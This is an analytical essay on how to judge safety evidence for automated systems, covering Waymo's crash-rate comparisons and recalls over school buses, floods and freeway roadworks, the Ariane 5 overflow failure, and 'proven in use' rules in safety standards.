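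The choice of streets within each square could instead bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in one set of data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars use slow streets more often than human drivers do, instead of the main road nearby, the reweighted benchmark doesn't correct for this, because it is still based on the human mix of the two. Lower speeds lead to milder injuries, so the comparison would favor Waymo most on serious injuries.

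Researchers have tried to agree on rules for such comparisons in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), studies that follow it should match crash outcomes with the right measure of exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. A comparison of crashes per mile can still fail on any of these points.

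The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one automated car drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first car has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 percent fewer. Tesla publishes its figures in miles per collision.

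Waymo designed its method to comply with the checklist. The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, is a safety researcher at Waymo, so compliance is weaker evidence that the method is sound. The rules are still sensible, and a critic can use them to fault Waymo's comparison, for example for leaving out time of day.

### Checks by insurers

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies of its safety. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. The team's 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. It found that Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over the same distance, 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians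 and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. In *New Study*, a summary for the public, Waymo cautioned that the serious-injury figure came from a small number of events.

The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published both papers after peer review. Reviewers can judge a method, but they rarely recount the crashes. Waymo also publishes the crash list, the miles and the map squares so that anyone can repeat the calculation, which is a better response than peer review to the criticism that Waymo is evaluating its own safety record. Federal rules require Waymo to report all injury crashes, so it can't choose which ones to reveal.

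The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared how often other people made insurance claims for damage or injury against Waymo and against human drivers. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. They also reflect responsibility to some extent, since a driver who runs into the back of a stationary taxi has little basis for a claim against the taxi's operator. The researchers calculated the human rate from insurance policies grouped by postal code, weighting each code by Waymo's miles there. This accounts for location less precisely than the map squares do, because people also crash away from home.

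Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* describes a larger study of 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. These reductions are somewhat larger than those in Waymo's crash counts, which is consistent with other drivers causing many of its remaining crashes.

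Waymo employees co-wrote Swiss Re's studies, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own count in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

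The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's vehicles had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own 82 percent. This is the best available reply to the objection about authorship, although IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage data.

The IIHS results vary more by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4 percent more, on a small sample. The San Francisco figure is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there. Part of the gap must be because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. Chen and colleagues also note that some California police forces send the state few or no records of such crashes, which can make human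 drivers look safer than they are. If IIHS used the plain city average, reweighting by Waymo's driving pattern would raise the 35 percent reduction to about 53 percent. These factors don't fully explain the gap, and the safest conclusion is that Waymo's advantage in minor crashes is smaller and less certain than its advantage in injuries.

### Which human drivers?

The benchmark is an average of human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Jacobs objects that an attentive, sober driver would be a fairer comparison. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current conditions on the roads, which include drunk drivers. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

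Both points are reasonable, but a passenger choosing between a taxi and their own careful driving needs to know how Waymo compares with careful drivers. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Swiss Re's larger study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Those percentages imply that drivers of newer cars had only about 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers in general, so better cars explain little of Waymo's lead.

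Waymo may compare less favorably with professional drivers than with drivers in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and found 15.5 per million miles for Uber's human drivers and 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo had then driven just under a million miles there, so its figure is based on only 14 crashes, and the true rate could have been from about 8 to 24. Waymo says that public data on ride-hailing drivers don't cover a wide enough range of outcomes for a proper comparison. Without such data, the record can't establish how much safer Waymo is than the drivers it most directly replaces.

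### Changing software and rare deaths

Waymo combines the crashes of every software version it has used without a human driver, so its good overall result might be due to versions no longer in use. Waymo answers that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the total would leave too few crashes in each part. Its mileage figures support the first point. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and 37 percent of all its driverless miles date from the first half of 2026.

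Subtracting one cumulative update from the next gives a rough estimate of Waymo's recent performance. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 862 expected crashes and 155 observed. The figures through June imply 1,024 and 183. In the three months between, Waymo had about 28 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 162, a reduction of 83 percent. Because of rounding, the reduction could be anywhere from 80 to 86 percent, and any revision of the earlier data would also change it. Still, there is no sign that the cumulative reduction depends on better results from older software versions.

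The reduction in serious crashes rose from 85 percent at 56.7 million miles to 92 percent at 170 million miles, as Waymo (2026) reported in March, and then to 95 percent. With so few serious crashes, the increase may be due to luck rather than better software.

A single bad software version could still go unnoticed. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version in service for four weeks covers about 16 million. At the usual rate, it would be expected to have 0.2 serious crashes. Even if it tripled that rate, the most likely number of serious crashes would be zero.

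Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Waymo doesn't report them separately and says it has not driven far enough to find a significant difference. It has driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet without any deaths would need for such a comparison, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's service in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. Another car then hit him and drove off, and he died in hospital.

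At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in crashes if human drivers covered Waymo's mileage, with a 20 percent chance of one death or none. If that motorcyclist is the only death, the formula for one failure requires 435 million miles, which Waymo could reach in the spring of 2027 at its present pace. Each further death would increase the required mileage. For now, Waymo points to the much larger drop in serious injuries and to simulations of past fatal crashes, discussed later. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, though the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between machines and human drivers.

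### What a crash rate leaves out

A driverless car that stops in the middle of a street can hold up a bus or an ambulance without touching anything. Waymo correctly points out that it counts the crash if another vehicle runs into its stopped car. But if two other drivers collide while swerving around the stopped car, the comparison leaves the crash out, because nothing touched the Waymo. The human benchmark has the same gap. Whether this favours Waymo depends on how often its cars stop in awkward places compared with human drivers, which can't be determined from crash reports or mileage.

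The crash rate also doesn't measure how much help the cars get from people. When a car can't interpret a situation, it can request more information from a remote worker. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found the service in line with industry practice. Efficiency depends on how many requests the cars make, how long they wait for an answer and how many workers the fleet needs. Two fleets with identical crash rates could differ tenfold in all of these. Waymo's downloadable data files cover miles, crashes, benchmarks and locations, so outsiders can use them to check its safety but not how much human labour it uses.

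A problem can lead a company to withdraw a service without affecting its crash rate. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal records listed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the problem did not show up in the city's crash count.

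## School buses, floods and roadworks: Waymo's recalls

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction sites led to a safety recall in July 2026. The company had already filed one recall because its cars passed stopped school buses and another because they drove into floodwater. In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and explains how it will fix the problem. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it could fix them without notifying other owners.

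The table summarises Waymo's reports to NHTSA.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filed | 10 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Cars | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Software affected | Releases from 20 August 2025 until the fix of 5 November | In use since March 2022 | In use since March 2022 |
| Known events | 12 citations and at least one uncited event | 1 | 6 in Phoenix, 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
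| Remedy when filed | New software | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no trouble around school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path while children were still boarding.

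The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued past the extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. They installed corrected software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault.

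Journalists had separately reported on a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet with over 100 million miles, adding 2 million a week, had probably done this before. The fleet had, but if Waymo is right about when the fault appeared, most of those miles were driven before then.

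The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor reviews the footage and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars.

### After the November update

Waymo told the district on 5 November that the software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Some of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old software, since the rollout wasn't complete until 17 November.

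That explanation can't account for the later violations. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a district car park, with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district then recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing its total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in 7 of the first 22 recordings.

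Waymo refused to suspend service during school hours. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. It later spoke of "material improvement".

The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a road with two lanes in each direction. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the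 extended stop arms. Another car followed it.

Changing the rule about blocking buses would not have corrected the worker's answer. The software was also uncertain about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, and it accepted the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin violations.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation fits the earlier videos either. The recall describes cars that stop, or begin to stop, and then continue, but Koopman says many of the cars in the videos did not visibly slow down. If Koopman is right about the videos, at least one other fault was present from the start.

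In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update didn't necessarily make things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while NHTSA had many more months afterwards to find incidents. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the two periods.

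### What a fix has to show

The earlier incidents should count against Waymo's cars until there is evidence that the update removed their causes. Engineers can start by re-running each recorded encounter with the new software. If the car now stays stopped in all of them, the diagnosis is probably right for those cases. An incident that the diagnosis doesn't explain, such as one in which the car never slowed, needs a separate fix.

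The new software also needs its own record with stopped school buses. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 encounters without a violation to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars pass illegally less than once in 1,000 encounters. If there is one violation, it takes about 4,700 encounters in total.

Waymo should be able to collect this evidence quickly. Education Week (2026) quoted its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying in January that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If only 1,000 of those a week involve a bus with its lights flashing, Waymo would reach 3,000 in three weeks. The violations in December and January show that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it greatly. Measuring any improvement would require the number of encounters before and after the update.

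Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging for Austin, where every bus has cameras. But the period includes the summer holidays, and in places without such cameras a violation will usually go unrecorded. (A later section covers how to combine the record from before an update with the record after it.)

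### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove into it. The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

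Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding might occur. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before an official flash-flood advisory went out. A journalist's ride home, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The robotaxi got stuck in a flooded church car park, then entered a flooded road at normal speed, and finally stopped under a bridge after taking the lane with more water. Waymo staff twice had to reverse it out. Waymo said official alerts are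 only one of the ways it monitors the weather, but accepted that the flooding came before the advisory. It later suspended service in Atlanta and five other southern cities.

It happened again in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, but suspended the whole service only that morning.

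### Freeway construction zones

One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. None of them recognised the signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of freeway closures and responded to them.

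On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. In some or all of these cases, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It may also have failed to recognise the construction zone. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

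Waymo designed the new software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car down if it might be in one. It also gave its remote workers more scope to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June.

### Why the total rate hid these faults

When Austin complained about the school buses, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it can't show how the cars behave around school buses, because a fault in a rare situation has almost no effect on the total.

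Suppose a situation occurs in one mile out of every 100,000, and a car fails in one of every ten such miles. In a million miles, the car meets the situation ten times and fails once, on average. There is still about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that it would complete a million-mile test without failing.

Now suppose that one failure in 100 leads to an injury crash. The number of extra injury crashes per million miles is

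1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01

Adding this to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles gives 0.68, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82 percent. Over 271 million miles, the cars would fail 271 times and add fewer than three injury crashes to a total of about 183. A total of that size typically varies by 13 or 14 through chance alone.

The fault would be easier to see among serious crashes, of which Waymo has had only three. If all the extra crashes were serious, that count would nearly double. But the reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 95 percent to about 90, which most people would still consider excellent.

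Waymo's cars probably encounter school buses far more often than once every 100,000 miles. Thousands of encounters a week, over a few million miles of driving, would be roughly one every thousand miles. The school bus fault didn't affect the crash rate because none of the known violations led to a crash.

New places, seasons and kinds of road also bring situations that are rare in the miles already driven. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area account for 89 percent of the miles in Waymo's published crash comparison, which does not include San Antonio. Waymo had also driven little on freeways. The bus fault could have gone unnoticed for months while schools were closed. At 2 million miles a week, a faulty release in early June might have covered 20 million miles before school buses returned in the autumn.

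### What incidents can prove

One failure can refute a claim that a car reliably handles a situation. The San Antonio car detected the water and drove in, which was enough for Waymo to recall 3,791 cars. Because the cars share their software, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the others would make the same mistake. Nobody would assume this about thousands of human drivers because one person drove into a flood.

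Several similar incidents can reveal a common cause, as they did when Waymo's engineers investigated the rise in illegal passes. But incidents with a common cause are not independent trials. If the seven Bay Area cars all encountered the same badly placed cones, they provide little more evidence about other construction sites than one car would have.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* compares shares of vehicles, and finds that one in four Waymo cars in Austin had illegally passed a school bus, against one in 263 ordinary cars. Koopman, who assumes a larger Waymo fleet, puts the shares at 12 percent and about 1 percent. But a taxi that works all day meets more school buses than a car that is parked most of the day. If it meets ten times as many,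 Waymo's rate per encounter is about 6.5 times that of ordinary cars on the first figures, and about 1.2 times on Koopman's.

The district's police also said that about 98 percent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Koopman concludes that human drivers learn from a fine better than Waymo's cars learn from an update. The figure is weak support for this, because if about 1 percent of drivers receive a citation in a semester, then about 99 percent of those already cited would avoid another over a similar period even if they had learned nothing. Violations in Austin fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district installed cameras, which is better evidence that people respond.

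In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which software version was running in each incident. Peña's "thousands" can't replace the missing number of encounters, because it covers the whole country and the district's count covers only Austin. Dividing the district's count by it would make the failure rate look too low.

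### Narrowing the operating conditions

A company can keep its cars out of a situation before it knows why they fail there. Waymo did this within a day of the San Antonio flood, and it has twice done the same with freeways. Koopman argues that Waymo should also have treated stopped school buses as outside the cars' approved operating conditions until it could prove that the cars reliably stop for them.

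The harm done by a restriction depends on how broad it is. The Austin district's demand would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Many passengers would have switched to human-driven cars, which crash more often and also pass school buses, as five did on 12 January. This is a fair objection to a general ban, but a much weaker one to the narrower measures that Koopman suggests, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. Those would mean a detour or a short wait for passengers, and Waymo should have tried them after the first violations that followed the update.

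Restrictions work only if the company can recognise the situation in time to apply them. It can plan around school bus timetables, but the Atlanta flood came before the advisory. A car therefore still needs a safe response when it meets an excluded situation, and in Atlanta, stopping before the water would have been one.

Keeping cars out of a situation also stops them from collecting evidence about how they handle it. Before lifting the restriction, the company therefore needs evidence from other sources, such as simulations, closed-track tests or trips with a safety driver on board.

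Waymo's return to freeways in spring 2026 shows how a restriction can end too early. The first measures covered planned closures like those the cars had missed in Phoenix, and within a month of the first restrictions other cars were driving between cones in the Bay Area. The June software addressed both problems. On 17 November, however, California regulators barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), a local report by Focal News that does not describe the incidents.

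## Ariane 5 and the rules for software "proven in use"

Waymo's school bus fault came from new software on familiar streets, but software can also fail when engineers move unchanged code to a new machine. This happened to Ariane 5, a European rocket, on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software was practically the same as that of the older Ariane 4, which was still in service. About 30 seconds after lift-off the software shut itself down, and the rocket broke up less than three seconds later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

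### Two identical guidance units

Ariane 5 carried two guidance units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its orientation and movement. The two units had the same hardware and software. One supplied the main computer with data for steering, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

Before launch, each unit has to calculate which way is down and which way is north. This calculation, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 5, alignment served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. As Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed, the value passed that limit.

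| Seconds after the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

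The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system at an altitude of about 4 kilometres.

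The backup unit ran the same program as the active unit and measured the same motion, so it calculated nearly the same value and was almost certain to fail from the same software error. A second unit protects well against random hardware failures, because both units will rarely break on the same flight.

The specification made this worse by requiring a unit's processor to shut down after any exception, an error that the program detects while running. Shutting down makes sense if a broken part caused the exception and a healthy backup can take over. On this flight, the requirement caused two units with working hardware to shut down. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available estimate.

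### Why nobody had protected the conversion

The alignment function kept running after liftoff because it was designed to handle interruptions to Ariane 4's countdown. If the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, realigning would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket could miss a short launch window. Keeping the function running for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control and restart the countdown quickly. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989.

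Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this code. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Such caution is sensible, since any change can introduce a new fault.

The designers also left out the check deliberately. They had looked for every operation that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk. Checks take up computing time, and the designers wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the processor's capacity. They protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this.

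The designers were right about Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds of flight kept the horizontal bias below the limit with an adequate margin. But the board found that they had not fully analysed the values the variable could take after lift-off. They did not justify their choice in the program code, and the volume of other documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners later agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, which removed the most obvious occasion to revisit the choice.

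### A true record of the wrong trajectory

Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's. Suppose the horizontal bias grows in proportion to that velocity and reached 8,000 on a typical Ariane 4 flight, less than a quarter of the limit. On Ariane 5 it would have reached 40,000, which is over the limit. With the same proportional growth, any Ariane 4 peak above about 6,550 would have led to an overflow on Ariane 5.

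No Ariane 4 flight had failed in this way, but that record was irrelevant to Ariane 5 because the overflow, which was bound to happen on Ariane 5's trajectory, could not happen on Ariane 4's. By the rule of three, 10,000 Ariane 4 flights without a failure would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 percent, without once testing the conversion at Ariane 5's speeds. The clock error at Dhahran had stayed hidden in much the same way while Patriot crews ran their computers for only a few hours at a time.

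A log of successful flights doesn't show how close each one came to failing. A log of each variable's highest value next to its limit would have shown how much room was left. An engineer could then have multiplied the horizontal bias by five to check whether it would stay within its limit on Ariane 5. The board similarly recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the flight software about the size of its inputs, check the range of every variable, and state openly any restrictions on using the equipment.

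The project missed two chances to find the fault by testing. The first was at the supplier, which tested the guidance unit under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but never simulated Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Although no test bench can reproduce the acceleration of a launch, engineers could have mounted the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it simulated accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

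The second chance was at a facility where engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the guidance units, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models, partly because the units counted as already qualified and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought the decision risky, because it relied on the unit's earlier tests or its use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the actual flight, and it failed in the same way.

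### What the standards require

In safety standards, "proven in use" means that a component's service history is sufficient evidence for using it again. It lets engineers use a component that nobody developed according to the standard. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. Its first edition, from 2000, includes guidance on software with a service history, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces. The main conditions are these:

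1. The component's specification has not changed, and anyone who adds up experience from several sites counts only the version they intend to use. (The next section is about software that has changed while its surroundings have not.)
2. The past inputs resemble the future ones. For a complex component, the developer also has to establish which of its functions people have really used.
3. The component has been in service for at least a year, in different applications, and for long enough to support the claimed failure rate, without a safety-related failure.
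4. Users have an effective system for detecting and recording failures.

The amount of past operation required depends on the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that specifies how reliable a safety function must be. The table gives the standard's figures for 95 percent confidence. For functions that work continuously, the figures are in hours instead of demands.

| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Demands needed without a failure | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Hours needed without a failure |
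|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. Three million hours is about 342 years for a single unit, or 3.4 years for 100 units. For level 4, even 10,000 units would need 34 years. The same guidance's threshold for field experience in general is only ten systems, 100,000 operating hours and a year of service. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a failure can't rule out a rate of 3 failures in 100,000 hours, which is too high even for level 1.

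Long service by a few copies also provides too few operating hours. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls working for the American nuclear regulator on a company's claim that its software was fit for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing. One copy running continuously for 50 years accumulates about 438,000 hours. Reaching the 3 million hours for level 1 would take seven such copies.

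The standard's guidance also includes a calculation of how likely it is that past use has exercised everything in a program. Suppose a program has 4,000 properties that need testing, and each run tests one of them at random. After 75,000 runs, the probability that at least one property remains untested is approximately

4,000 × (1 − 1/4,000)^75,000 = 0.00003

This requires every property to have the same chance of coming up in each run. On Ariane 4, the chance of an oversized horizontal bias was zero, so no number of flights would have tested how the software handled one.

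Functions that deal with faults are another common gap. The guidance gives the example of a routine that checks for broken hardware. If no hardware breaks during the service period, the service history doesn't show whether the routine works. Flights without an exception likewise can't show what a guidance unit does after one. According to *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a page by the industrial controls maker Omron, a proven-in-use claim under IEC 61508 can replace the standard's rules for avoiding design faults, but not its requirements for how a system behaves after it detects a fault, which was half of the problem on Ariane 5.

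The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has its own proven-in-use argument. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists it in part 8, alongside procedures such as change management and the qualification of software components. Part 10 (ISO, 2012) has a worked example that defines the component, analyses what has changed and sets target values. An analysis of changes is useful only if it also covers the component's surroundings, because an analysis of the component alone would have revealed little wrong with Ariane 5's guidance software.

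The 61508 Association, an industry body, calls the requirements "very demanding" in its *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023). It says users need recorded hours of use, a history of software revisions, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable, and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. The user has overall responsibility for the claim, even if a supplier does the assessment.

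Failure reporting is probably the easiest of these conditions to overestimate. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, a 2019 blog post, points out that people have little incentive to report a fault that did no harm, and that backup systems make most faults harmless. If a pump controller fails and its backup takes over, the plant keeps running and the failure may never be logged. If only one failure in five is logged, level 3 would require 150,000 clean demands instead of 30,000, but a user can't make that correction without knowing what share of failures goes unreported.

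### Leaving familiar conditions without noticing

*Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), an excerpt from the conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, uses Ariane 5 as the classic example of a service record that no longer applied. It warns that software can move outside the conditions of its past use in ways that are hard to see, and names data limits, timing and exhausted resources as possible causes.

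The 16-bit integer was a data limit. A timing problem could arise if a program has always received its sensor readings promptly but gets them late after engineers install another program on the same computer. Resources could run out if a program uses a little more memory every hour and its new owner runs it for a week instead of a day. In the last two examples the component and its task are unchanged, so an engineer who examined only the component would find nothing wrong. Koopman and his co-authors note that functionally unrelated parts of a system can cause such problems.

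They also describe a variant of the argument in which a company tests self-driving cars with a safety driver and removes the driver after enough safe miles. As with Tesla's supervised driving, the car and the driver achieved that record together.

They want anyone who makes a proven-in-use claim to explain how the system will stay within its historical conditions, for example by detecting changes in its surroundings or by restricting where it operates. They add, correctly, that designers may rely on assumptions they are unaware of, so some risk remains even after a thorough review. Ariane 5 is a poor example of this, because the designers had put the horizontal bias on a list of seven variables at risk, and a reviewer with that list and the new trajectory could have found the problem.

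### Service history as part of a wider case

Service history is still useful, because years of use at many sites expose software to combinations of inputs that no tester would think of. New software has no such history and will have faults of its own. If the Ariane 5 engineers had written their guidance software from scratch, they might have avoided the overflow but introduced a worse fault. Keeping the old software was defensible, but they also needed to test it on the new trajectory.

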